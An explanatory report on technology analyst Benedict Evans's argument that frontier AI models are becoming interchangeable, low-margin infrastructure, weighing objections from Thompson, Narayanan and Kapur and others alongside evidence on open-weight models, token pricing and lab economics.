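# Benedict Evans on AI models as commodities, data-centre spending and bubble risk

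## Who Benedict Evans is and what he argues

Benedict Evans is a technology analyst who studies where the money goes when the technology industry changes direction. In recent years he has focused on generative AI, software such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that produces text, pictures or computer code on request. He argues that the leading AI models are nearly interchangeable, that no company has a self-reinforcing lead, and that the models will probably become low-margin infrastructure while the profit goes to products built on top of them. He calls this argument provisional. He also tracks how much the largest technology companies are spending on data centres, and asks what they will have bought if he is right.

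Evans started as an investment banking analyst covering telecoms companies, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026). The Computer History Museum's *Benedict Evans* also lists jobs in strategy and business development at the mobile operator Orange and the broadcasters Channel 4 and NBC Universal. He then worked as an independent analyst of the mobile business before joining Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, in 2014. Evans (2026) says he worked there until 2019, while Stratechery says he left in 2020. He has been independent since, and in *What matters in tech?* he describes his work as mostly "trying to work out what questions to ask".

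He publishes essays, a weekly newsletter and large slide presentations. The newsletter had 24,000 subscribers when Elmer-DeWitt (2014) introduced him to Fortune readers in *Mobile is eating the world*; different pages of his website now give figures between 150,000 and 200,000. The presentations go back to 2013. In 2025 he moved from one a year to two because things were changing so fast, as Business of Software's *AI Eats the World* (2025) noted. The four from 2024 to spring 2026 are all titled *AI eats the world*, so quotations from them need a date. His *Presentations* page also lists companies he has presented for, including Alphabet and Amazon, whose spending he questions, and several telecoms operators, whose history he uses as a warning.

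### The vocabulary

Companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as labs. A frontier model is one of the most capable language models available at a given time. Labs usually keep these models on computers they control and sell access to them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The cost of training a model is mostly fixed, staying about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Inference, which means running the finished model for users, costs more as use grows. Labs measure and price that use in tokens, units of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one.

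Both activities need data centres full of specialised chips. Spending on such long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex. Evans most closely follows the capex of the big four (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta), which the trade press often calls "hyperscalers".

A commodity is a product whose suppliers are interchangeable to the buyer. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, gives oats, coal and paper as examples, and agrees with critics that individual AI models are commodities too, but disputes that this will keep the labs from making money. If one farmer charges a mill more for oats, the mill can buy from another, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of supplying them. If the price of using a model only just covered inference, a lab would have nothing left over to pay for training, and Evans reckons that the labs build a new frontier model every six to nine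 months.

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it, so a lead in users reinforces itself. A messaging app that all your friends use is hard to leave even if a rival works better. Windows had a version of this because people bought it for the programs, and developers wrote programs for it because people had bought it.

Value capture is the share of a technology's economic benefit that a company keeps as profit. Analysts often picture the AI industry as a stack, with chips and data centres at the bottom, models above them, and applications at the top. A company that moves up the stack moves closer to the end user.

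### Platform shifts

Evans sees generative AI as the latest platform shift, his term for a change in the technology around which the industry organises itself. He says these shifts happen every 10 to 15 years, and that the earlier platforms were mainframes, PCs, the web and smartphones. In the May edition of *AI eats the world*, Evans (2026) describes the usual consequences. Investment and new companies move to the new platform, and new gatekeepers emerge within the technology industry. Everyone outside the industry has to decide whether the new platform is a tool, a source of revenue or a threat to their existence.

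His standard example is Microsoft, which dominated the PC era until, he writes, smartphones "made it irrelevant". That overstates it a little. Wilson, a blogger who heard Evans speak at an event called NashTech Connect in early 2026, reports a milder version in which Microsoft later rebuilt its position through cloud computing, but was far less dominant than before. Evans also doubts that early leads last. In the November 2025 edition of *AI eats the world*, he points out that the first company to enter the market did not win in PCs, browsers, search, social networks or smartphones. He also lists things that once looked like the future and were not, such as web portals and WAP, an early system for putting the web on phones. The pattern suggests that OpenAI may not keep its lead, even though its chatbot has by far the best-known name. But four completed shifts are a small sample, and Evans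 chose where one ends and the next begins, so the pattern is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for predicting who will win.

He concedes that AI differs from PCs, the web and smartphones in one way. With those, people in the industry knew the physical limits of what could happen in the next year, such as what a phone could not do or a network could not carry. With large language models (LLMs), he wrote in November 2025, "we don't know how much better this could get". According to Wilson's account of the talk, this is because nobody really knows why the models work as well as they do. Evans illustrated the point with two senior people at Google. Its co-founder Sergey Brin had declared the race to artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability) "afoot", while Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI lab, thought reaching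 it would take several more breakthroughs.

The concession matters to the argument because a model that pulled far ahead of its rivals and stayed there would not be a commodity. Evans does not seem to expect one. The description of the podcast *AI Eats the World* (Evans and Torenberg, 2025) leaves open whether AI is another platform shift or something nearer in scale to electricity. In another interview, he rejects the comparison with electricity, according to notes fs.blog published with it. By the May 2026 presentation, he was calling AI "only as big a deal as the Internet or mobile", according to Podcast Digest's *The most rational take on AI you’ll hear this year*. He added that the right comparison was the internet in 1997, when most of what people would eventually do with it did not exist yet. That presentation omits the slide about physical limits, although near the end he advises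 his audience to "presume radical uncertainty".

### The provisional thesis

Evans put the whole argument on one slide in May 2026, under the title "A provisional thesis". As numbered premises, with the conclusion last, it goes like this:

1. Chat is a poor interface, and general use needs apps.
2. The labs cannot build all the apps, or get their models to generate them.
3. Models are commodities and have no network effects.
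4. So models become infrastructure, and innovation moves up the stack.

He wrote above it that "these might be the wrong answers, but hopefully they're the right questions". Budd (2026), in *What Designers Should Take From Benedict Evans’ Latest AI Deck*, read the presentation of nearly eighty slides as a set of perspectives more than a neat argument. Evans summed it up on the podcast as "80 slides of saying we don't know".

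Evans complains that chat starts with a blank screen, so the user has to think of something to ask without knowing which tasks the model handles well. He compares this with the first spreadsheet software, which an accountant could see the use of at once, but a lawyer would have found clever and had no use for. As evidence, he points out that many people use ChatGPT but most use it little. OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 5% pay. From the totals that users reported after OpenAI sent them year-end summaries, Evans works out that at least 80% sent fewer than 1,000 prompts in 2025, which is under three a day. In a 2026 passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he wrote that ChatGPT has not changed people's lives if they cannot think of anything to do with it on an average day. OpenAI speaks of a "capability gap" between what models can do and what people do with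 them, which to Evans sounds like a way to avoid admitting that the product does not yet fit the market.

But light use does not prove that chat is the cause. In November 2025 Evans asked whether the explanation was "just early" or "a harder problem", and the figures fit either one. If habits are just slow to form, the first premise is much weaker.

The second premise starts from how much software companies already use. Evans cites a count by the software firm Productiv that a typical large American company runs 400 to 500 applications, whereas a company in the mainframe era had one. Each application reflects someone's decision about how a particular job should be done. Evans fully accepts that AI has made code much faster and cheaper to write, but he maintains that the hard part has always been knowing what the code should do and where it fits in the market. He quotes an unnamed consultant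 who spends half his time moving clients from Excel to a database and the other half moving them back. A lab could in principle sell a model that generates any app on demand, but the customer would still have to know which app to ask for.

Evans's third premise concerns the models themselves, and his wording varies from slide to slide. Two slides before the thesis, he writes that models "do seem to be commodities" so far, and limits the claim to most general and consumer use. On the next slide he contrasts software, which needs little capital and earns high margins thanks to network effects, with LLMs, and puts question marks after "no network effects", "commodity" and "low margin". He drops the question marks on the thesis slide. According to *SuperAI 2026* (2026), a set of Chinese-language conference notes on a talk he gave in Singapore that June, he argues that nobody can stay in front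 because the labs all have the same data, techniques and chips. The fs.blog notes add that he doubts large incumbents have much of a data advantage, because training mainly requires vast amounts of general text, which is easy to get.

Evans distinguishes the model from the brand built on it. ChatGPT has a level of public recognition that its rivals lack, and he wrote in November 2025 that market position was not a commodity, "so far". A familiar brand can keep customers for years. But ChatGPT does not become more useful to one person when someone else signs up, so its lead does not reinforce itself as Windows' lead did.

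Evans takes his idea of infrastructure from the mobile industry, where he began his career. Mobile operators, as he tells it, sell data at prices that have little to do with what it is worth to the customer. They built a trillion-dollar industry, but other companies developed the uses for it and took the value. He suggests the same may happen with tokens. Demand now exceeds supply by so much that labs can charge according to the return a customer gets, but he thinks they are unlikely to have pricing power in the long term. So infrastructure can be huge and expensive and still be disappointing to own. Evans compares this with the ambition of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to sell intelligence on a meter as "a utility like electricity or water".

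The conclusion depends on the second and third premises together. If the labs could make most of the apps themselves, they could earn their profits from those apps, and the similarity of their models would hardly matter. If one lab's model were clearly better, app makers would have to pay that lab's price. Even if models are commodities, their margins may not be low. A textbook commodity has many sellers, but very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and a few sellers of similar goods can sometimes keep prices well above cost. Evans allows for this. In November 2025 he gave aircraft, chips and Amazon's cloud business as industries where companies had won on scale, and Wilson heard him suggest that models might come to resemble semiconductors, with a few companies and no single winner.

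### How his view developed

Evans was much less definite in 2024. In the November 2024 edition of *AI eats the world*, he left open whether models would keep improving as the labs made them bigger, and whether there would be enough chips, power and training data to find out. He gave a slide to the phrase "We have no moat", meaning no lasting protection against competitors, but the words came from a leaked 2023 Google memo. According to a reader's summary of the May 2025 presentation, posted by topherjaynes (2026) in a Hacker News thread on *AI eats the world (Spring 26)*, the models already showed signs of becoming commodities, and the interesting questions had moved to products, errors and adoption by companies.

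In a November 2025 presentation that he was taking to Slush, a technology conference in Helsinki (Evans, 2025), Evans saw "no apparent moats" after three years of spending. He still wrote only that models "may be close to commodities". In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, Dubach thought this too cautious and argued that the evidence already pointed more clearly to commoditisation, with value flowing to applications.

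The essay "How will OpenAI compete?" followed in February 2026. In Benedict's Newsletter (2026), Evans summarises its argument that OpenAI has no unique technology or network effect, that its many users are not very attached to it, and that the established technology companies have caught up with its models. He set out the four-part thesis three months later. His confidence grew in steps, and the question marks beside the thesis suggest that he was not yet fully confident. Evans gave his latest presentation, *AI Questions*, at Slush in November 2026.

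## Whether frontier models are interchangeable, and who then profits

Evans's essay *How will OpenAI compete?* is about one company, but most of its argument applies to any lab. He argues that about six organisations have models of roughly equal ability, that no known mechanism would let one of them build a lead the others could not match, and that people who use an application neither know nor care which model it runs on. If he is right on all three points, owning a frontier model gives a lab very little power over the businesses built on it.

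### How close the models are

In February Evans counted "something like half a dozen" organisations with competitive frontier models, overtaking each other every few weeks. A company could still drop out, as Meta had at the time, or fail to reach the frontier, like Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. He put the Chinese labs about six months behind.

Much of Evans's evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. In his November 2025 presentation, he showed the best models' scores as a percentage of the leader's on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and LMArena, where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. He describes the leaders as very close, though he notes on the slide that the axis starts at 90%. A different chart in the May 2026 presentation tracks an aggregate score for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the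 Chinese labs over about four years.

Evans does not trust benchmarks much. In November he called them "problematic, gamed, saturated", and in the essay he wrote that they are all "wrong" but show the same picture. Labs can game a benchmark by tuning their models to it. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer separate them. The agreement among benchmarks is therefore weaker support than it seems, because saturated tests would produce similar scores even if the models differed a good deal on harder work.

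Percentages of the leader's score also understate the leader's advantage. If the leader answers 95% of questions correctly and a rival answers 90%, the rival has about 95% of the leader's score but makes twice as many mistakes. LMArena's ratings work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A model rated 1,350 has 93% of the rating of one at 1,450, yet it would lose about 64% of their head-to-head votes. A heavy user could easily notice a gap that looks tiny on Evans's chart.

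How often the lead changes hands is better evidence. Willison (2025), *LLM digest*, counts four changes in the best coding model in November 2025 alone. The following summer Anthropic's Fable led for a couple of weeks, until OpenAI's GPT-5.6 roughly matched it, as Evans (2026) wrote in *12 July 2026*, an issue of his newsletter. That same week Elon Musk's xAI and Meta released models that were not far behind, although both companies had stopped being contenders in 2025. Evans concluded that it was "entirely unclear" what barriers to entry there were apart from cash. By October Meta had released Muse Wonder, which Patience (2026), *Edition 15*, describes as its first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

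Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts fewer contenders, naming only OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies defining the course of AI. The difference is mostly about how close to the lead a lab has to be to count. Evans's argument can still hold with two leaders, as long as neither can pull far ahead of the other, but a customer who needs the very best model then has much less choice than "half a dozen" implies.

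### Why no lead has lasted

Windows, Google Search, iOS and Instagram all had network effects so strong that no amount of money or effort let a rival catch up. Evans says language models have no such mechanism "we know of", though he describes what could create one.

The most obvious candidate is continuous learning. Today a lab has to retrain a model to improve it after release. If a model could keep learning from the work people gave it, and every user benefited, the lab with the most users would have the best model and attract still more users. That would be a real network effect, and OpenAI would start with an advantage. Evans answers that nobody can plan around a breakthrough that has not happened.

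Proprietary data might have a similar effect. Models have not been trained on the data in companies' accounting and sales systems, or on the millions of spreadsheets inside investment banks. But a lab can sometimes buy such data or pay people to produce it, and so can its rivals. The older platform companies already have plenty of data about users.

In July 2026 Evans added two more possibilities in *Ways to think about token pricing*. One is that frontier models might diverge, with each lab clearly ahead in a different field and able to charge more there. The aggregate scores in his May chart would be a poor guide to this, because two models with the same average can have quite different strengths. Coding is a good place to look because every lab prioritises it, and the four changes of leader in one month suggest that specialising had not protected any lab's lead by then.

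Or one lab might do everything better than the others for years. Evans points out that Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple all had to win that way before network effects took over. Nicolas's case for the labs rests on this possibility, arguing that AI is a race, so what matters is "who stays ahead" rather than who has a position to defend. Evans accepts that some companies have managed this for long periods, but he calls it an aspiration, not a strategy. Anthropic may have come closest. Second Thoughts reports a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, but also calls its contest with OpenAI "too close to call".

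By July Evans was putting the burden of proof on those who expect a lab to dominate the market. Every path to dominance, he wrote, requires something to change. That is a fair description of the market in mid-2026 but a less reliable forecast, because he also says that nobody knows how much better the models can get.

### ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's market position depends on ChatGPT's users. In February, Evans put their number at 800 to 900 million a week, and the reported figure later passed 900 million. The 5% who pay amount to about 45 million customers.

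Evans thinks most of ChatGPT's other users are barely attached to it. He writes that the 80% who sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025 use it a couple of times a week at most, but the figure doesn't show that. Someone who asks two questions every morning sends 730 messages a year and is still within the 80%. The totals also cover all of 2025, and he concedes that use probably grew during the year. He has more direct evidence from a survey, in which far more American teenagers said they use chatbots a few times a week or less often than said they use them several times a day. He also asks why OpenAI announces weekly users and not daily ones.

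OpenAI has tried to strengthen its users' habit of using ChatGPT. The chatbot can remember earlier conversations, which makes it more annoying to leave, but Evans calls this stickiness rather than a network effect. He thinks OpenAI moved into advertising partly to pay for giving free users its more expensive models, but he doubts that a better model will help someone who cannot think of anything to ask.

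Evans expects companies to compete on brand and distribution when their products are hard to tell apart. Google and Meta can offer a chatbot to people who already use their other products, and he says both have gained share quickly. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude models were often at the top of the benchmarks in February, but almost no consumers had heard of them.

This is why people compare ChatGPT with Netscape, the company whose browser introduced many people to the web in the 1990s. Microsoft had a similar browser and a way to get it onto nearly every PC, and Netscape lost. Evans thinks browsers and chatbots also share a weakness as products, since each is a box for input and a box for output, with little room for new features. In his view, the last successful new ideas in browsers were tabs and typing searches into the address bar. He thinks Microsoft gained little by winning, though,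 because the experiences that mattered on the web, and the profits, came from other companies' websites.

ChatGPT has not declined as Netscape did so far, and its reported user count was still rising in May 2026. In the interview that fs.blog summarised, Evans also compared ChatGPT to Google, saying it had captured the brand position in AI as Google did in search. Google has kept that position for more than two decades. Dubach thinks Google's case is different because each search helped it improve its results, whereas a lab trains its models largely on public text that does not depend on how many users it has. If he is right, OpenAI would have to keep its position through its brand alone. That may be possible, but we can't tell from either precedent how long it would last.

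### Whether the model's owner has any power

The third step in Evans's argument is about companies that build on someone else's model. Nobody using Snapchat cares whether it runs on Amazon's cloud or Google's, and Evans expects the same of AI. An app sends a request to a model in a data centre and gets an answer back, and the user never learns which model it was. With Windows, by contrast, the user had to own the system the developer had written for.

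Evans says OpenAI lacks power, which his medieval history professor defined as the ability to make people do something they don't want to do. Microsoft, Apple and Facebook could make developers and customers use their systems whatever they thought of them. Evans asks whether OpenAI has that power when its competitors have built the same thing.

OpenAI's best hope may be to become the connection between other companies' services. A user might ask ChatGPT to find a recipe on Instagram and order the ingredients from Instacart, a grocery delivery company, through one ChatGPT account. If everyone had to connect through OpenAI, it would have a network effect. Evans doubts this will work. Complicated products rarely fit into a simple standard interface, because users eventually hit an exception and need the real app. The companies would also resist. Instacart makes all its profit from showing ads,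 he says, so it has little reason to let ChatGPT stand between it and its customers. If Google offered a rival system, a developer could support both with less work than it takes to make iPhone and Android versions of an app.

There is some evidence that companies can switch models without their customers minding. Evans noted in his July newsletter that Microsoft was apparently starting to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own for AI features in Excel and Outlook.

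But customers' indifference is not enough to support Evans's argument. Snap's engineers care about Amazon's cloud even though Snapchat's users don't, and Evans concedes that developers have good reasons for choosing one cloud over another. In July he described cloud computing as three leading companies with "good margins". His argument is also weakest for software development, where demand is currently strongest. He attributes the surge in AI use in early 2026 essentially to that one activity, and programmers often choose their model themselves and have strong opinions about it. They can still switch if a better model appears, so their preference for a model does not make them loyal to the company behind it.

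### What TSMC gets from being almost alone

Evans thinks AI could end up with fewer than half a dozen frontier labs. He compares it with semiconductors. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. Under Rock's Law, the cost of a state-of-the-art chip factory doubled every four years, or 32-fold in twenty years. Dozens of companies once made the most advanced chips, but now there is really only TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. AI might follow the same path, with each token getting cheaper to produce while the fixed cost of staying competitive rises until only a few companies can afford it.

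Even the survivors might not do very well, because a supplier can be nearly alone in its market and still capture little of the value that others create with its product. TSMC has what Evans calls a de facto monopoly at the cutting edge, but its 2025 net income of $53 billion was less than half of Apple's, as he points out in the July essay, and Apple is only one of the companies that depend on advanced chips. Developers don't write apps for TSMC as they did for Windows and the iPhone.

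This is a good answer to the claim that the last labs standing must end up owning the technology industry, but it does not show that they would earn low margins. TSMC is very profitable, and Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, cite it as one of two exceptions among the six capital-intensive industries they studied, alongside cloud computing. In their account, TSMC escaped thin margins by becoming a near-monopoly, and the cloud companies by making it expensive for customers to leave. Evans often treats the two questions as one when he uses the phrase "low-margin commodity infrastructure". A lab with TSMC's economics would not be the next Microsoft, but it could still earn good returns for its shareholders. Evans does allow in July that prices could settle at high or low margins, with or without many competitors, and he says that analogies have no predictive value.

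Nvidia is a more awkward case for Evans. It designs the chips at the bottom of the AI stack and has about 80% of the market by revenue, according to Wing's *software ate the world now hardware is eating software*. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, it sold $75.2 billion of data-centre products at a gross margin of about 75%, for a gross profit of roughly $56 billion. Some of that profit reflects a shortage that may pass. But Nvidia also owns CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, so moving to another supplier can mean rewriting code. This makes its position closer to Microsoft's with Windows than to TSMC's. Nvidia fits Evans's view that lock-in is what matters, but it has that lock-in at the bottom of the stack.

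Narayanan and Kapur agree with Evans that the models are largely undifferentiated, and they use the Bertrand paradox, a result in economics, to explain why even a small number of labs might not keep prices up. Suppose two labs sell identical tokens that cost $1 per batch to produce, and both charge $3. Either can take all the customers by charging $2.90, so the other drops to $2.80, and this continues until both charge about $1. The result depends on the products being identical, customers being able to switch easily, and each lab having enough capacity to serve everyone. The last condition clearly did not hold in 2026, but Narayanan and Kapur expect the capacity shortage to be temporary.

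Evans thinks the labs cannot build all the apps. Narayanan and Kapur reply that the labs do not need to build them all, and that products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, are already less interchangeable than the models inside them. Their most ambitious example is an AI agent that works with every team in a company and learns things nobody has written down. Replacing it would be like losing a long-serving employee from every department at once. That would give the lab power in Evans's sense, which is why Narayanan and Kapur expect companies to resist this product most. Microsoft and other established software firms also want to sell such an agent.

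The profit may not go to software companies. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* uses Evans's benchmark chart to argue that competition between similar models leaves most of the new value with users, who pay far less than the technology is worth to them. Evans tends to describe value as moving from the models to whoever builds applications on them. But if AI makes applications cheap to build, their makers could face the same price competition as the labs.

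### Thompson's objection

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a strong case that agents had made models less interchangeable. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. It needs a model and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and checks whether the result works. In *Agents Over Bubbles*, Thompson (2026) argued that Claude Code became dramatically more useful in December 2025 because of changes to its harness, not the new model released the month before. Profit tends to go to the part of an industry where a company has joined two pieces that work better together, as Apple does with hardware and software. If model and harness have to fit each other, Anthropic and OpenAI are in that position, and models "are not and will not be commodities".

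His main example was Microsoft, which had been telling customers that models were interchangeable. But it built Copilot Cowork, an agent launched as part of a $99-a-month subscription, around Anthropic's model and harness together.

Six months later, in *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) had "wavered". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told him that the arrangement was temporary and that the company would use its own harness with models from several suppliers. Nadella has an obvious interest in saying this, and Thompson notes that the product took a while to match his description. But Thompson had also been building his own harness, and found it very difficult but possible. According to Mission Cloud's *The Next Platform War*, he had already written in June that models are commodities and most of the value flows elsewhere.

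Other evidence supports the first half of his original argument and undermines the second. benn, in *Your agent will be your undoing*, cites research from Meta in which changing the harness around the same model produced a sixfold difference in performance on one benchmark. He adds that building a model takes billions of dollars, while building an agent takes a computer and a few days. Tunguz, in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, reports a test by Endor Labs that ran two models in their makers' own harnesses and then in one from Cursor, a competing coding tool:

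| Model | Score in its maker's harness | Score in Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 61.5% | 87.2% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | 87.2% | 91.1% |

Both models did better in the competitor's harness, and the gap between them fell from 25.7 percentage points to 3.9, so most of the apparent difference between the models came from the harness. This was one coding test, and other kinds of work might give different results, but it suggests that the harness matters a great deal and that the labs have no special advantage in making one.

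### Models that outsiders cannot use

Evans can only compare models that the labs have released. In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. The companies were struggling to make these models safe enough to release, and some staff wanted to reserve future ones for internal use. Some of what these models could do was already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other problems.

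A public leaderboard would not include models that labs keep private. Meta could match every model on sale and still be far behind what Anthropic and OpenAI were using privately. If those two also used their private models to speed up their research, the gap might widen without anyone outside seeing it.

The reports do not show that either company has a lead over the other, since both apparently have such models. A lab also earns nothing directly from a model it keeps to itself. But Mills describes an option under discussion in which the most capable models stay inside the companies and outsiders get access only through products for business, science and other fields. Then an independent developer could not swap one frontier model for another, because neither would be for sale. The public models might be perfect commodities while the labs made their money from work that only the private ones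 could do. Evans's thesis does not account well for that possibility, although he said in July that a model able to do the whole job might let its owner charge for the outcome.

Dubach, who thinks Evans is too cautious about commoditisation, would expect even this advantage to disappear. He argues that if one lab builds artificial general intelligence, others will probably do so at about the same time, and competition will push the price down towards the cost of running it. The gains would then go to customers, such as a drug company that finds better drugs. He takes seriously the possibility that one lab could establish itself before the others get there, but says leads have lasted months, not years. His example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 2 matched within six months. Both models were public, though, so the example doesn't show how far apart the labs'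 unreleased models were.

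## Cheap open models and the price of tokens

Labs that sell similar models can still set their own prices, but open-weight models threaten that ability. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone with a data centre can sell access to it without having to recover the cost of training. Access to an open model is therefore a true commodity. A closed model can still cost more, but only by as much as buyers value its extra quality.

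### DeepSeek and the $6 million model

Investors first took this threat seriously in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its open-weight model R1 on 20 January, and a week later Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 17%, according to Every's *DeepSeek’s Big Week*. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value that day. DeepSeek had reportedly built R1 for about $6 million, and if a leading model cost that little, the labs might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

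DeepSeek had put the computing cost of training V3, the earlier model underneath R1, at about $5.5 million. Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek*, complained that people were treating this as the full cost of creating R1. The figure left out research, staff and servers. Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* quotes an estimate that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, with another $944 million in operating costs. The software engineer Sean Goedecke compared the $5.5 million with comparable figures for American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that one of its Sonnet models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and Goedecke thought V3 had cost perhaps half as much as its American equivalents, which is a real saving but much smaller than the headlines implied.

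At a conference in London that May, Evans used the larger number, saying DeepSeek had been built with around $1.6 billion (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*). That overstates the cost of a single model, because the same servers can train many models. But it fits his view that cash is the only barrier to entry. His argument did not depend on models being cheap to make, which the investors selling Nvidia had assumed they were.

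He had already treated DeepSeek as a sign of commoditisation in March. In *9 March 2025*, an issue of his newsletter, Evans (2025) called an agent named Manus "a little bit of another DeepSeek", provided its demonstration was real and the model was its own. Some people suspected that it was Anthropic's Claude with extra tools. In the same issue, he discussed reports that OpenAI might charge $2,000 to $20,000 a month for research agents. He thought automation was very unlikely to end up costing more than people, especially if the labs had no moats.

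Microsoft's Satya Nadella was more optimistic, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource when technology makes its use more efficient. The Effective Altruism Forum post *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies* agrees that cheap models would help companies such as Microsoft, which can add them to their existing products, but predicts that a price war would hurt a company like OpenAI that mainly sells AI. If a lab halves its prices, its revenue grows only if customers use more than twice as many tokens.

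### What sets the price of a token

In his July 2026 essay on token pricing, Evans writes that a token's price lies between what it costs the seller to supply one more and what the buyer gains from using it. Suppose a lab spends 20 cents running a model to fix a software bug, and the fix saves the customer $50. Any price in between leaves both better off. If the data centres are full, the lab can sell to whoever will pay the most. If they have spare capacity and several models can fix the bug, competitors will push the price down towards 20 cents.

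Nobody knows what supply, demand, cost or return will be in a few years. New data centres are coming, labs keep finding ways to run models with less computing power, and a new model may need far more or far fewer tokens than the last one for the same job. Software development drove the surge in demand in early 2026, and Evans calls it a fairly small field. He thinks that if something equally useful appeared for hundreds of millions of consumers, today's data centres could not support it at any price. He compares modelling all this in detail to making a five-year broadband forecast in 1998. The forecast might be nearly right about the first year, but it would be little help in predicting the eventual shape of the market.

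He therefore asks four broader questions, including how many uses need a frontier model. Some tasks already work well on a small, old model running on a phone or a company's own computers, while others improve with the most expensive model available. Most are somewhere in between, and a better answer has to be worth the extra money.

Evans also asks whether the best models will keep improving, and whether improving them will keep requiring more computing power. A lab can charge a premium for its newest model only until cheaper ones catch up. If progress slows, efficiency gains and new data centres will eventually bring down the price of the best models too.

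The other two questions are whether several labs will keep offering equivalent frontier models and how much of a finished product the model can supply by itself. Both affect who gets the money. Besides a model, a legal or accounting product needs private data, a way to fit into the customer's working day, a sales team and support. If a separate software company provides these and can choose between models, the lab may keep little of the revenue.

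The labs need good answers to several of these questions at once. If five companies sell frontier models, they will not earn high margins even if the models are indispensable, and a lab with no competitors will still not make much if few people need its model.

Evans describes two extremes. In one, there are "two or three giant minds that run half of everything", and their owners can charge what they like. In the other, models are like databases. There are millions of databases, some huge and some tiny, and most of the money goes to companies that build software on them. He imagines automatic routers auctioning each task among hundreds of low-margin suppliers, with a benchmark company taking a fee every time.

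Evans thinks the market is currently moving towards the second extreme, but he says that anyone who picks one outcome now is "just guessing". A year or two of falling prices would therefore fit his view without proving it.

### How much a lab has to sell

Evans writes that the gross margin on inference is reportedly 40–50%. At 45%, a lab that sells $100 of tokens spends $55 running the model and has $45 left for everything else. The largest of its other expenses is training the next model, which Evans said in July cost far more than the labs' revenue.

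The following example is illustrative, and ignores salaries and other overheads. To break even, a lab's gross profit has to equal its training bill, so it needs revenue equal to the training bill divided by its gross margin:

| Gross margin on inference | Revenue needed if training costs $20bn a year | Revenue needed if training costs $40bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | $44bn | $89bn |
| 20% | $100bn | $200bn |

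A fall in margin from 45% to 20% hurts a lab more here than doubling its training bill. But if training costs more than a lab's entire revenue, no margin is high enough to cover it. The lab then has to grow until training takes up a smaller share of revenue, or persuade investors to keep paying the difference.

The margin depends on an accounting assumption about how long servers last. Running costs include depreciation, which spreads the cost of a server over the years its owner expects to use it, and Evans asks whether that should be five years or seven. Suppose $35 of the lab's $55 in running costs is depreciation over seven years. Over five years, depreciation on the same servers would be $49 a year, and the margin would fall from 45% to 31%. To cover a $20 billion training bill, the lab would then need about $65 billion of revenue instead of $44 billion.

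### Cheap models in 2026

The open models of 2026 came much closer to the frontier than most people expected of cheap models. On 16 July the Beijing lab Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights before the end of the month. Winnerman (2026) reports in *The Layer War* that K3 came first in six of seven categories on a leaderboard for front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see. It finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly half the cost per task of the top American models.

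Winnerman says that China had "just made the model a commodity", and connects this to a fall of more than 20% in chip shares. Moonshot's announcement cannot have caused most of that fall, because the fall began in late June and Winnerman measures it only to the day after the announcement. One leaderboard for one kind of programming is also weak evidence of how well the model handles other work. But businesses pay for front-end code, and they could now get it from a model that Moonshot was about to give away.

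Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

Whether Opus or Ergo is the better buy depends on what a failure costs. If an attempt costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo, Ergo saves $90 per hundred tasks but fails on 20 more of them. It is therefore cheaper overall only if finding and repairing a failure costs less than $4.50. A programmer's time costs far more than that, so Opus is the better buy for a company that has to check the work by hand.

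If an automatic test can spot the failures, though, the company can try Ergo first and send only the failed tasks to Opus. The average cost falls to about 45 cents, not counting the test, and Anthropic loses 65 of every 100 sales even though its model is clearly better. The routers in Evans's second extreme matter so much because they let customers use a cheap model for the easy part of a job without accepting its mistakes on the hard part.

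Some customers seem to be doing this already. In October the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, cited figures from the expenses company Ramp showing that token prices had fallen 41% since July while use had risen 50%. Customers were therefore spending about 11% less on tokens. Use would have had to rise 69% to keep spending level. Over those few months, use grew as Nadella had predicted, but not enough to make up for the lower prices.

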